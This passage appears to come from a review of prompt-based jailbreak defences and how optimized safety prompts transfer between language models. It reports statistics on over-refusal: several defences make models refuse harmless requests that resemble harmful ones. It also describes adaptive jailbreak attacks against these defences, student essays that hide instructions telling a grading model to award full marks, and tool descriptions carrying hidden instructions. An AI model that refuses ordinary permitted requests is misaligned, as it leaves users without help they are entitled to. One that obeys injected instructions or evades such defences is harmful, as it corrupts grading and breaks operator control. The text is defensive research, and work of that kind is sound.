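| Llama-2-7B (source) | 31.9% → 6.7% (79% stopped) | 9.4% → 5.0% (47%) | 4.2% → 2.0% (54%) |
| Vicuna-13B | 65.6% → about 18% (73%) | 50.3% → 32.5% (35%) | 43.0% → 31.9% (26%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.6% → 9.3% (78%) | 36.3% → 29.4% (19%) | 21.1% → 18.0% (14%) |
| GPT-4 | 22.3% → 9.0% (60%) | 33.8% → 31.2% (8%) | 14.8% → 13.5% (9%) |

Against every attack except GCG, the suffix works best on its source model, Llama-2-7B, less well on Vicuna, and worst on OpenAI's models. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this order if the search had partly fitted the suffix to Llama-2-7B. Measuring retained gain would obscure the order, because Vicuna's gain against PAIR is 17.8 points, four times the source model's.

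The results against GCG look better, but GCG is easy to disrupt. On JailbreakBench, rephrasing the input cut GCG's attack success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 4%, and the three other baseline defences each cut it to 1%. On GPT-4, GCG accounts for almost two thirds of the suffix's total reduction in attack success rate across HarmBench's six attacks, so the six-attack average makes the suffix look more general than it is.

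### Stronger attacks and more refusals

Zhou and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker optimizes a jailbreak with the suffix already in place. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's attack success rate on Vicuna rose from 16% to 20%, and GCG's rose from 0% to 1%. Both stayed at 0% on Llama-2-7B.

An outside test soon gave a much worse result. In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an adaptive version of GCG against the published suffix for Llama-2-7B and measured an ASR of 92%. Both teams ran GCG for 500 steps, so a longer search doesn't explain the difference, but the scoring might explain part of it. Xiong and colleagues checked for refusal phrases, so harmless nonsense counted as a success, while Zhou and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content. Even without a defence, GCG's ASR on Llama-2-7B was 55% in one study and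 2% in the other.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports a 98% attack success rate for adaptive attacks against RPO on HarmBench.

An optimized suffix can protect poorly even without an adaptive attacker or a change of model. The RPO team also released a suffix tuned for Starling-7B, which has weaker safety training. When Xiong and colleagues tested the suffix on that model, GCG's ASR fell from 100% to 78% and AutoDAN's from 99% to 98%. Zhou and colleagues believe that RPO strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. If so, a suffix would help little on a model that rarely refuses, whichever model it was tuned on.

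A stronger tendency to refuse should cause more over-refusal, and RPO's objective doesn't penalize this because the search uses only harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues reported no unnecessary refusals, but their evidence came from general tests of ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, GPT-4's score fell from 9.32 to 9.20 and Vicuna's from 6.57 to 5.96. The researchers also noticed that models sometimes mentioned the suffix, mainly when replying to short messages, and suggested adding it only to longer ones.

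In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and ran seven jailbreak attacks on HarmBench requests. On Vicuna-7B, RPO cut the average ASR from 54.4% to 10.9% but raised refusals on OR-Bench from 5.3% to 32.4%. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the average ASR from 22.4% to 4.2% and raised refusals from 15.8% to 23.5%.

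Counting every failed attack as a refusal, which is only roughly right, lets us convert these figures into discriminability (d′) and refusal criterion (c). On Vicuna-7B, d′ rises slightly, from 1.5 to 1.7, while c falls from 0.86 to −0.39, so most of the apparent safety gain there is extra caution. Llama-2-7B does better, with d′ rising from 1.8 to 2.4 and c falling from 0.12 to −0.50. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose much less, from 0.5% to 4.3% on Vicuna-7B. The OR-Bench figure would matter more to a company whose users ask about medicines or computer security.

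Outside tests can also find a defence more effective than its developers did. Chen and colleagues found that RPO cut AutoDAN's ASR on Vicuna-7B from 84.7% to 10.0%, while in Zhou and colleagues' own test on Vicuna-13B it fell only from 65.9% to 59.5%. The models differ in size and the suffixes may differ too, but whatever the cause, a single published figure is a poor guide to what another team will measure.

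### RPO's formal guarantee

The RPO paper also presents a mathematical guarantee for unseen requests and attackers. Let τ be the attacker used for tuning and ζ the one that turns up later. The gain is the reduction in ASR, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and p is the probability that ζ is stronger than τ on a random request. As printed, Theorem 3.4 amounts to:

$$\text{gain}_{\text{new requests},\,\zeta} \;\ge\; \text{gain}_{\text{tuning requests},\,\tau} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \;+\; n\,p$$

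The square root is the allowance that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single prompt chosen in advance, where n is the number of tuning requests. With n = 25 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.24 (24 percentage points). A measured gain of 44 points would therefore guarantee only 20 on new requests, even against the same attacker, and a gain of 4 points would guarantee nothing. The true allowance should be larger, because the search chose the suffix using those same 25 requests. The theorem also doesn't cover a change of model.

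A more basic problem is that a larger p in the last term of the printed formula raises the guaranteed gain, whereas Zhou and colleagues write that the defence may degrade more when the new attacker is likely to be stronger. With n = 25 and p = 0.1, the term adds 2.5, or 250 percentage points, but no ASR can fall by more than 100.

The error is that the paper defines the gain against a new attacker as the undefended model's ASR against ζ minus the defended model's ASR against τ. A stronger ζ breaks the undefended model more often, which makes the suffix look better. The calculation omits the defended model's ASR against ζ, which is the quantity a developer needs.

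It is easy to write a bound that goes in the right direction. Let q be the probability that ζ does better than τ against the defended model on a random request. Then:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix},\,\zeta} \;\le\; \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix},\,\tau} + q$$

On requests where ζ does no better than τ, the ASR can't rise, and on the others it can rise by at most 100 points. The bound is correct but offers little reassurance, because no one can know q before seeing the new attacker, and someone designing an adaptive attack tries to make q as large as possible.

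### PAT: giving harmless requests a weight

PAT also tunes a short string against an attacker, but its objective includes harmless requests. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, place a 15-token prefix before the user's message. During tuning, the search also maintains a 20-token attack string, which it adds after each harmful request. It updates the two strings in turn:

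$$a \leftarrow \arg\min_{a}\; \mathcal{L}(\text{comply} \mid d, x, a)$$

$$d \leftarrow \arg\min_{d}\; \Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\text{answer} \mid d, b) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{refuse} \mid d, x, a)\Big]$$

Here d is the defensive prefix, a is the attack string, x is a harmful request and b is a harmless one. Each 𝓛 is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the named kind of response. The first update changes the attack string to make the model more likely to comply despite the current prefix. The second changes the prefix to restore refusals while keeping normal answers to harmless requests likely. In practice, each update swaps tokens using GCG's gradient-guided method, so the strings improve gradually and neither search reaches a true minimum.

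The weight α ranges from 0, where the search optimizes only for refusals, as RPO's does, to 1, where it optimizes only for normal answers. Mo and colleagues found that a smaller α made the model safer but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A longer prefix had a similar effect. The tuning data contained 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary questions typed into Bing. The ordinary questions help keep the prefix from disrupting normal use. They probably help less with harmless requests that sound dangerous, which Mo and colleagues did not test.

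PAT can also tune one prefix on several models at once. The search adds up their gradients to choose candidate tokens, then adds up their losses to pick the best swap. This favors tokens that work on all the source models over tokens that work on only one. The models must share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise a swap at one position wouldn't mean the same thing in each model.

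The prefix was trained only against an attack string resembling GCG. The tests added four other kinds of attack: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and ICA, which places a few examples of harmful answers before the request. The average ASR over the five attacks still fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B, with a separate prefix for each model.

The prefixes also worked on other models. A prefix tuned on Llama-3-8B cut GCG's ASR on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%. One tuned on Vicuna-7B cut it to 1%, so the transferred prefix kept about 99% of the gain. Transfer worked best between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which Mo and colleagues attribute to similar design and training data. For OpenAI's models, they tuned one prefix on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together. It cut PAIR's ASR from 63% to 5% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% on GPT-4.

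The prefix even cut GPT-3.5's ASR from 32% to 2% on requests in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits. Mo and colleagues suspect that a meaningless prefix carries over better to other languages and codes than an English one, which would go against the common view that readable prompts transfer best.

These results are much better than RPO's on HarmBench, but the tests were easier. The harmful requests in the evaluation came from AdvBench, as did the tuning requests. The GCG strings used on OpenAI's models came from Vicuna, so they were not adapted to the prefix. For GCG, AutoDAN and ICA, Mo and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. They used a stricter test for PAIR and TAP, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4 rated the answer ten out of ten for harmfulness.

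The prefix did worse when attackers could work around it. Mo and colleagues' main tests assume that attackers don't know the prefix, which is optimistic because many system prompts leak. They therefore repeated four of the attacks with the prefix visible to the attacker.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | No prefix | Prefix, ordinary attack | Prefix, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
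| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

On average, the prefix lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 72 points against ordinary attacks and by 50 against adaptive ones, a retained gain of 69%. On Llama-2-7B, the adaptive ASRs are 9–15% and the retained gain is 72%. The prefix still helps a lot, but an attack that works about once in five tries will soon succeed if the attacker can repeat it. The adaptive attacks were also fairly modest if they kept the main tests' limit of five rounds for PAIR and TAP. RPO also looked strong in its designers' own adaptive tests, so the adaptive ASRs here are best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker can achieve.

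Later defences have moved away from strings of odd tokens. Xiong and colleagues' Defensive Prompt Patch uses a genetic algorithm to search readable sentences. Its best suffix for Llama-2-7B was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." This cut the average ASR over six attacks from 51.5% to 3.8% without mentioning safety, so a prompt can be readable without it being clear why it works. A separate suffix for Mistral-7B reduced the average from 98.5% to 2.0%, but the average over a slightly different set of adaptive attacks was 46.9%.

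The prompt's position also mattered. In three runs on Llama-2-7B, prompts tuned as suffixes had an average ASR of 15% against adaptive GCG, versus 57% for prompts tuned as prefixes. This could be a disadvantage for PAT, although the comparison used a different search method.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that edits characters in the user's message before the model receives it, without adding a prompt. A single editing rule worked across all the models in its tests without retuning.

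### A hand-written reminder for comparison

It is unclear how much of these gains required optimization. Mo and colleagues compared PAT with a self-reminder, a hand-written system prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness and refuse if an answer could be harmful. The table gives the average ASR over five attacks, with MT-Bench scores in brackets.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | PAT |
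|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70.8% (6.55) | 70.8% (6.58) | 1.8% (6.68) |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.6% (6.75) | 1.4% (6.60) | 0.8% (6.78) |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2% (8.39) | 6.4% (5.57) | 2.6% (8.06) |
| GPT-4 | 15.2% (9.32) | 4.2% (6.28) | 0.8% (8.77) |

The reminder achieves 98% of PAT's safety gain on Llama-2-7B without any search, but it achieves no gain on Vicuna-7B. A developer who switched from the first model to the second would therefore have a retained gain of zero. This fits the idea that a written instruction mostly relies on safety training the model already has.

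The Vicuna figures may reflect a mistake in running or recording the test, however. The ASR is the same with and without the reminder on all five attacks, to the percentage point. PAIR and TAP write new jailbreaks in response to the model's answers, so five exact ties are unlikely if the reminder changed those answers at all. The safest conclusion is that the reminder helped Vicuna-7B far less than Llama-2-7B, though its effect may not have been exactly zero.

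On OpenAI's models, the reminder provides most of the safety gain, but it lowers GPT-4's MT-Bench score by about three points, compared with about half a point for PAT. The main benefit of optimization there is a prompt that interferes less with ordinary answers, which the α term should encourage.

Xiong and colleagues found a similar trade-off with RPO. On Llama-2-7B, a self-reminder, a sentence that anyone could write, cut the average ASR over six attacks from 51.5% to 6.3%, while RPO's suffix cut it to 16.8%. But the reminder also lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 81.4% to 64.8%, compared with 79.2% for RPO. For a company that cares mostly about ASR, the self-reminder was the better defence against these attacks.

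The two studies used different self-reminders, however. Xiong and colleagues told the model to be "a responsible Llama-2" and avoid harmful or misleading content. The wording that Mo and colleagues called a self-reminder opens a different defence in Xiong and colleagues' study, Goal Prioritization, which adds worked examples. Results for "self-reminders" can therefore differ between papers because the prompts differ. On Mistral-7B, Xiong and colleagues used a reminder that addressed the model as ChatGPT, and the average ASR fell from 98.5% to 48.2%. It is unclear whether using the right name would have lowered it further.

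Simple safety prompts can still help newer models. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), two prompt-based defences raised the share of safe answers on all five models tested. For Qwen3-8B under jailbreak attacks, the share rose from 75.6% to 98.8% with one defence and to 93.1% with the other. When the model reasoned before answering, the same defences raised it from 52.0% to 90.8% and 77.4%, respectively.

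## Moving an optimized prompt to another model

RPO's suffix protected the model it was optimized on better than it protected any other model, while PAT's prefixes seemed to work almost as well on new models. The suffix and the prefixes are all strings of odd tokens. Researchers have also moved optimized prompts written in ordinary sentences between models, and the results vary greatly by model.

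### Catching instructions hidden in student work

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studied a language model that marks student work. Some students hide instructions in their submissions telling the model to award full marks, which is a form of prompt injection. The defence is a prompt that has the model report whether a submission contains such instructions.

AEGIS improves attacks and defences in turn. Each round starts with the attack. A language model reads the current attack prompt and cases where it failed, either because the defence caught it or because the mark barely rose, and writes feedback on what went wrong. Another call rewrites the prompt using that feedback. AEGIS tests the new versions against the best defence so far and keeps the strongest. After several such steps, it freezes the best attack and improves the defence in the same way, using feedback on attacks that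 got through and innocent work that the model flagged. The main run had eight rounds.

The search ranks attacks and defences by these scores:

$$\text{attack score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ASR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{S_{\text{attacked}} - S_{\text{benign}}}{S_{\max} - S_{\text{benign}}}, \qquad \text{defence score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TNR}$$

ASR is the share of attacks that escape detection. S denotes the mark with the attack, without the attack, or at its maximum. Raising a mark from 8 to 9 out of 10 counts for much more than raising it from 1 to 2. TPR is the share of attacks that the model detects, and TNR is the share of innocent submissions that it lets pass. A defence that flags everything or nothing scores one half.

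During its prompt search, AEGIS stores old feedback and shows it to the model that writes new feedback, so that the model doesn't keep making the same suggestion. Without this store, detection fell by about 5%. AEGIS also collects feedback on missed attacks and false alarms separately, and dropping one of these lowered detection by over 10%. When Liu and colleagues froze the attacks and improved only the defence, the defence did worse on unseen attacks.

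The tuning used 50 articles written by a GPT model, while the test used real student work from a course at National Taiwan University. The test set had 143 submissions with injections that had earned full marks undetected, and 100 without injections. This makes it a fair test of the final prompt, although the students wrote their attacks without seeing that prompt.

The first prompt was a rather vague question about whether the text fitted the original task. After eight rounds, the prompt listed possible forms of manipulation, such as indirect appeals, conditional statements and requests to mention only strengths. It also instructed the model to report an injection if there was "any ambiguity regarding intent to manipulate grading criteria or outcomes". Detection rose from 8% to 84% on GPT-4.1-mini, the source model. Liu and colleagues then gave the same prompts to three other models.

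| Model | Attacks detected, first → last prompt | Gain | Retained gain | Share of missed attacks recovered | False alarms, first → last prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (source) | 8% → 84% | 76 points | – | 83% | 1% → 11% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% → 15% | 14 points | 18% | 14% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62% → 98% | 36 points | 47% | 95% | 19% → 8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4% → 39% | 35 points | 46% | 36% | 0% → 0% |

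The two Gemini models have almost the same retained gain, but Gemini-2.5-flash misses far fewer attacks with the optimized prompt. It already detected 62% of the attacks with the first prompt, so it could gain at most 38 points, which would be a retained gain of 50%, and it gained 36. Flash-lite could gain 96 points and still misses three attacks in five. The share of missed attacks recovered, which divides each model's gain by the largest gain possible for it, shows this difference much more clearly.

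The denominator is also questionable because the starting prompt was very poor. A hand-written prompt from earlier work detected 64% of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 9% false alarms. Measured against that prompt, the source gain is 20 points, not 76. The comparison doesn't include the hand-written prompt on the other three models, so we can't tell whether the optimized prompt would beat it there.

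The false alarms explain much of what went wrong on flash-lite. If we treat a flag as a refusal, we can calculate discriminability (d′) and the refusal criterion (c) as before. The source model ends with a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 0.1. Flash-lite's false alarm rate rounds to zero, so it is at most 0.5%, which puts its d′ at 2.3 or more and its c at 1.4 or more. With the same prompt, flash-lite therefore separates the two kinds of submission about as well as the source model does, but it flags a submission only on much stronger evidence. With the source model's threshold and a d′ of 2.3, it would detect about 85% of the attacks and flag 10% of the innocent work. These estimates are rough because there were only a hundred innocent submissions, but the difference in c is large.

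Liu and colleagues also ran the whole search on other models, for four rounds each. One caption attributes these prompts to GPT-4.1-mini, but the text describes separate runs and the numbers differ from those in the transfer test. The prompt tuned on flash-lite detected 89% of the attacks with 19% false alarms, while the fourth-round prompt from GPT-4.1-mini detected 21% with none. Yet d′, which measures how well attacks are separated from harmless inputs, is only about 2.1 for the prompt tuned on flash-lite. Tuning on the right model seems mostly to have found wording that made flash-lite raise the alarm readily enough.

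Even with a prompt tuned for it, GPT-4.1-nano detected only 34% of the attacks, so the model itself accounts for much of the problem. It kept the least of the safety gain, even though it is the only target from the same company as the source model.

The threshold can slip in the other direction too. The prompt from round two flagged 12% of innocent submissions on GPT-4.1-mini and 49% on Gemini flash. By the last round, the figure for Gemini had dropped to 8%, but nothing in the source model's results would have warned a developer who stopped early. (The appendix labels this column Gemini-2.0-flash, so the false alarms may belong to the older model.)

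### Refusal examples across 82 models

Three target models are too few to show what kind of model a prompt will suit. Helm and colleagues ran the largest test, on 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The defence is a single example placed before the user's request. The example contains a harmful request and a refusal, followed by an instruction to respond to the real request. The 220 candidate examples cover 11 kinds of harm, with 20 for each. The refusals came from models that attacks rarely succeed against, including 100 from Claude 3 Haiku, which was used because its refusals tend to include reasons. This is a narrow form of prompt optimization, since the search chooses from a fixed list and doesn't rewrite the examples.

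For each of 23 development models, Helm and colleagues tested all 220 examples against 99 attacks and selected the example with the lowest attack success rate (ASR). They then tested each selected example on 30 randomly chosen target models, using 550 attacks, and analysed the 51 target models that had received examples selected on at least three development models.

To find out whether similar models suit similar defences, they needed a measure of similarity that works without access to a model's weights. They used the models' answers. Every model answers the same set of questions, and an embedding model, a program that places texts with similar meanings close together, turns each answer into a vector. The distance between models a and b is then

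$$D(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert \mu_{a,j} - \mu_{b,j} \rVert^{2}}$$

where m is the number of questions and μ_{a,j} is the average vector of model a's answers to question j. Two models are close if they tend to answer the same questions in similar ways, whoever built them. A standard technique called multidimensional scaling can then place all the models on a map with only a few dimensions, keeping the distances roughly right.

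Optimized prompts transferred less well between more distant models. Helm and colleagues sorted the pairs of models into ten groups by distance and found a rank correlation of −0.88 between distance and the average drop in ASR. A correlation of −1 would mean that the drop shrank with every step to a more distant group. The correlation was −0.82 when a language model, rather than a search for refusal phrases, judged the responses.

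Those are correlations between group averages, so individual pairs must scatter much more. They also depend on the distance measure. The −0.88 figure uses D directly, but under the phrase-matching judge the correlation was −0.75 on an eight-dimensional map and −0.44 on a two-dimensional map, which could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Oddly, the two-dimensional map was the best for choosing a source for each target under that judge. The general trend looks real, but it doesn't give an exact rate of loss.

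Thirty of the targets had a development model from the same provider. Under the phrase-matching judge, a defence tuned on a model from the same provider did no better than one tuned on a random model (p = 0.98). A defence tuned on the nearest model did better, cutting ASR by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for the same-provider defence. It beat the same-provider defence on 14 targets, by a median of 8.7 points, and lost on 8, by a median of 0.8 points.

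A company's models don't all behave alike. When Helm and colleagues grouped the models by distance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in a group of three with GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Inflection 3 Productivity, apart from all the other Claude models. Provider may still be a decent guide for two releases of the same model line, but this comparison didn't examine that case separately.

The advantage of the nearest model was much smaller under the language-model judge, 22.1 points against 21.2. Before any defence, average ASR was 51% under phrase matching and 23% under the language model, since many answers contain no refusal phrase but don't help with the harmful request either. An example that teaches a model to decline in standard words would therefore produce a large measured improvement under phrase matching and a small one under the language model. This may be part of what the nearest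 model's example does.

Helm and colleagues also gave each target five unoptimized examples, drawn at random from the list. On the 30 targets, defences tuned on a randomly chosen model were not detectably better than these examples under the phrase-matching judge (p = 0.26), though they were slightly better under the other judge (p = 0.02). Selecting an optimized defence takes nearly 22,000 calls to each development model. If the source model is a poor match for the target, that work may improve very little on choosing refusals at random, and most of the drop in ASR comes from having some refusal example in the prompt.

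It is also unclear how much matching models matters once a good example is available. One example was the best choice for about 40% of the targets. On the 15 targets that received every development model's defence, using the nearest model's defence as the example cut ASR by 27.6 points, while using the best single example for all 15 cut it by 28.2. Under the language-model judge, both reductions were 15.0 points. Nobody could have identified the best example in advance, so choosing by distance is still useful. But it seems to work largely by avoiding mediocre examples, and less by fitting each model.

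A few development models are enough to get most of this benefit. Helm and colleagues picked three near the centres of different regions of the map, tuned a defence on each, and gave every target model the defence from the nearest of the three. This achieved 93% of the ASR reduction possible with all 23, or 99% under the language-model judge. Placing a new model on the map also takes little work. In a related test, answers to ten questions were enough to identify the most vulnerable quarter of the models fairly well, and harmless questions worked about as well as harmful ones.

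In a second experiment, Helm and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the system prompt. They tested Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with 100 different system prompts. Without the defence, its ASR ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the prompt. Transferred examples beat random ones on 91% of the targets, and using the nearest source was only one point better than using a random source. Tuning had selected the same example for 10 of the 21 development configurations. The 91% figure is probably somewhat generous because the test reused the 99 attacks from the tuning, but changing the system prompt seems to disturb the defence much less than changing the model.

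These figures count only refused attacks. Helm and colleagues also sent the development models 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in form or style. Adding the optimized example reduced compliance with these requests from 73% to 41%, or from 68% to 47% under the language-model judge. They then tested 11 models with attacks not used in the tuning and subtracted the rise in over-refusal from the drop in ASR. This gave a net gain of 2 points under one judge and a net loss of 2 points under the other. The defence should be at its best on these models, because the examples were tuned on them.

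The example made models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, which is close to a pure change in the refusal criterion. Over-refusal also transferred with the defence, and its rate on the targets did not differ detectably between nearest, same-provider and random sources. A developer who chose a source by ASR alone would be choosing between different amounts of caution. The harmless requests were deliberately awkward, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. But there was so little net safety gain to begin with that it is hard to say one survived the change of model.

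### Prompts optimized for accuracy

Researchers have tested transfer more often with prompts meant to raise accuracy than with safety prompts. These tests avoid the trade-off with over-refusal. Several also tuned a prompt on the target model itself, so the transferred prompt's gain can be compared both with its gain on the original model and with the gain from the prompt tuned on the target.

GEPA's own test produced some of the most encouraging results. Prompts optimized on Qwen3-8B retained 94% of their gain when moved to GPT-4.1 Mini, which was about 74% of the gain from tuning directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* that the transferred prompts even beat some other optimizers run directly on the larger model.

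In *Surrogate Fidelity*, by contrast, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used the same optimizer, GEPA, and found no average gain in accuracy when prompts were moved between models. They optimized a prompt separately for each of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. They then gave each model the prompts of the other ten. Over the 110 pairings, accuracy averaged 1.4 points lower than with the ordinary starting prompt. The transferred prompts changed fewer than one answer in ten.

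With 400 questions, chance could shift the result for a single pairing by a point or two, so the average is more informative than any one pair. The searches were also short, at 20 steps with 20 examples each, and a prompt that barely helped its own model would have had little benefit to transfer. Even so, a developer here would have done better, on average, to keep the starting prompt than to use one optimized for another model.

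*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, an optimizer that falls between these two. It revises a prompt using examples the model got right as well as ones it got wrong, and discards any revision that doesn't improve the validation score. After five rejections in a row, it compresses the prompt by merging repeated points and replacing case-specific instructions with more general ones. Shi and colleagues used GRACE to tune prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five hard reasoning tasks, then moved them to two other models. They did the same with PromptAgent, an earlier optimizer that learns only from errors and has no compression step.

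| Optimizer and target | Gain on DeepSeek-V3 | Gain on the target | Retained gain | Gain from tuning on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, Llama-3.3-70B | 16.7 points | 7.2 points | 43% | not tested |
| GRACE, GPT-4.1 | 16.7 points | 5.9 points | 35% | 19.5 points |
| PromptAgent, Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 points | 2.1 points | 18% | not tested |
| PromptAgent, GPT-4.1 | 12.0 points | 2.4 points | 20% | 15.2 points |

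Both target models had plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling effect can't explain the losses. GPT-4.1 could do the tasks, since a GRACE prompt optimized for it raised its score from 74.3% to 93.8%. The gain on the source model may be slightly overstated, because Shi and colleagues report the best test result among the top prompts, but that can't account for most of the gap either.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On film recommendation, a GRACE prompt optimized for another model raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 75% to 92%, compared with 97% for a prompt optimized for GPT-4.1 itself. On a task about geometric shapes, the transferred prompt raised accuracy from 43% to 52%, while GPT-4.1's own prompt raised it to 94.5%. On a task about what people know and believe, the transferred prompt lowered accuracy from 87% to 82.5%, though the same prompt had helped both DeepSeek-V3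 and Llama.

Lesort and colleagues used newer models and chess puzzles, which a program can score exactly. They took the best prompt for each of seven models and tested it on the seven others in their panel. Scores improved in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. They had picked each model's prompt by its score on the test puzzles, so luck probably inflates the gains on the source models.

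A large gain on the model a prompt was optimized for did not predict gains on other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain, but its prompt hurt five of the seven other models. The only prompt that helped all seven other models came from Jev 1.13, a weak player that chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. That prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%. The best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3% over three runs, though the comparison slightly favors Jev's prompt because it was selected as the best of many.

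The best transfer result after GEPA's comes from questions about images. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model look at the images that the target model had got wrong. The stronger model describes each image without access to the right answer, then looks for patterns across the failures and rewrites the prompt. The resulting prompts read like checklists, with instructions to read a chart's axes, units and legend before comparing values, look for small text, and find the abnormality in a scan before naming it.

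The researchers tuned prompts on three older models and moved them to Qwen3.5-4B, where they scored between 71.5% and 73.1%. The checklist tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself scored 75.0%. All three transferred prompts scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than one that TextGrad, a text-only optimizer, had tuned directly on Qwen3.5-4B. That advantage depends partly on the choice of TextGrad, since another text-only optimizer reached 72.0%, within the range of the transferred prompts. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger relative of the target model, wrote all the checklists, which may have made them suit the target unusually well.

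### Task knowledge and patches

The image checklists are the clearest example of prompts that contain knowledge of the task. Reading the units on a chart is good practice for any model. An optimizer that works from one model's errors can also produce instructions that correct a habit other models may not have.

Shi and colleagues show how this happens with an optimizer called APO, on a task much like ANLI. Its first revision added an instruction to look for negations and uncertain language, and accuracy rose from 89.3% to 94.6%. Later revisions added special rules, such as that denying a plan to do something doesn't contradict having done it. That rule is true, but by then accuracy had slipped to 91.1%, a drop of only two questions on a 56-question test. If rules like these don't help the model they were written for, or even hurt it, we can't expect them to help other models much.

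This would explain why GRACE's prompts kept about twice as much of their gain as PromptAgent's, since GRACE's compression step removes this kind of detail. Chlenski and colleagues explain their own result in the same way. They say a prompt adapted to one model's pattern of failures doesn't generally fix another's. They also have some direct evidence that models react differently to the same words. They gave all 11 models the same ten alternative system prompts and measured how far each prompt shifted a model's preference between the possible answers to each question. The shifts in one model explained only about 9% of the variation in another's. The figure was under 10% even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose answers agreed closely.

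The chess results also fit, but only loosely. SIMBA, the optimizer that worked best on Flash Lite, produced prompts made up mostly of solved positions, while GEPA, which worked best on Jev, wrote long instructions about how to choose a move. But a solved position is also a sort of chess knowledge, and the study didn't test which part of a prompt helped or hurt. A prompt's content also can't fully explain how well it transfers, because knowledge helps only if the new model lacks it. GRACE's film and geometry prompts came from the same optimizer and source model, but GPT-4.1 got most of the possible benefit from one and very little from the other.

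Most safety prompts add little information that a model lacks. Zheng and colleagues found that small models from 2024 could distinguish plainly harmful questions from harmless ones without any safety prompt, and Gupta and Tanwisuth found that wording mainly changes how readily a model refuses. An instruction to be more careful therefore corrects one model's threshold for refusing, and it will be too weak for a more permissive model and too strong for a more cautious one. The refusal examples from Helm and colleagues shifted the threshold in this way, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests by about the same amount.

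Other safety prompts do carry information. The final AEGIS prompt describes tricks that students use to influence a grade, and a prompt can list a company's rules about which account details a model may reveal, which the model couldn't guess. This information should transfer about as well as an image checklist. Flash-lite separated honest work from manipulated work about as well as the source model did, which suggests that the information in the AEGIS prompt transferred. The same prompt also contained an instruction to flag anything ambiguous, and the two models responded to that instruction differently.

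If that reading is right, a developer would not have to repeat the whole search to move a safety prompt to a new model. They could keep the description of what to look for and test a few versions of the sentence about doubtful cases on the new model, using harmful and harmless examples. None of these studies tried this. It would not have been enough for GPT-4.1-nano, which still missed two thirds of the attacks with a prompt tuned on it, when its false alarm rate was already 6%.

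## The same safety instruction across models and versions

Most safety instructions in use have never been optimized through a search. Someone writes a few sentences, checks that they seem to work and leaves them in the system prompt, and later the model changes. People should have been warier of this habit after Mo and colleagues' self-reminder stopped nearly every attack on Llama-2-7B but apparently none on Vicuna-7B.

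Newer tests of fixed instructions mostly use agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases, file systems and web browsers. A wrong tool call can delete a file or send a patient's records to a stranger, whatever the model writes afterwards.

### One safety prompt on 13 agents

Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests in *MCP-SafetyBench*. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. The model reads each tool's description before deciding whether to use the tool, and whoever runs the tool can hide instructions in that description.

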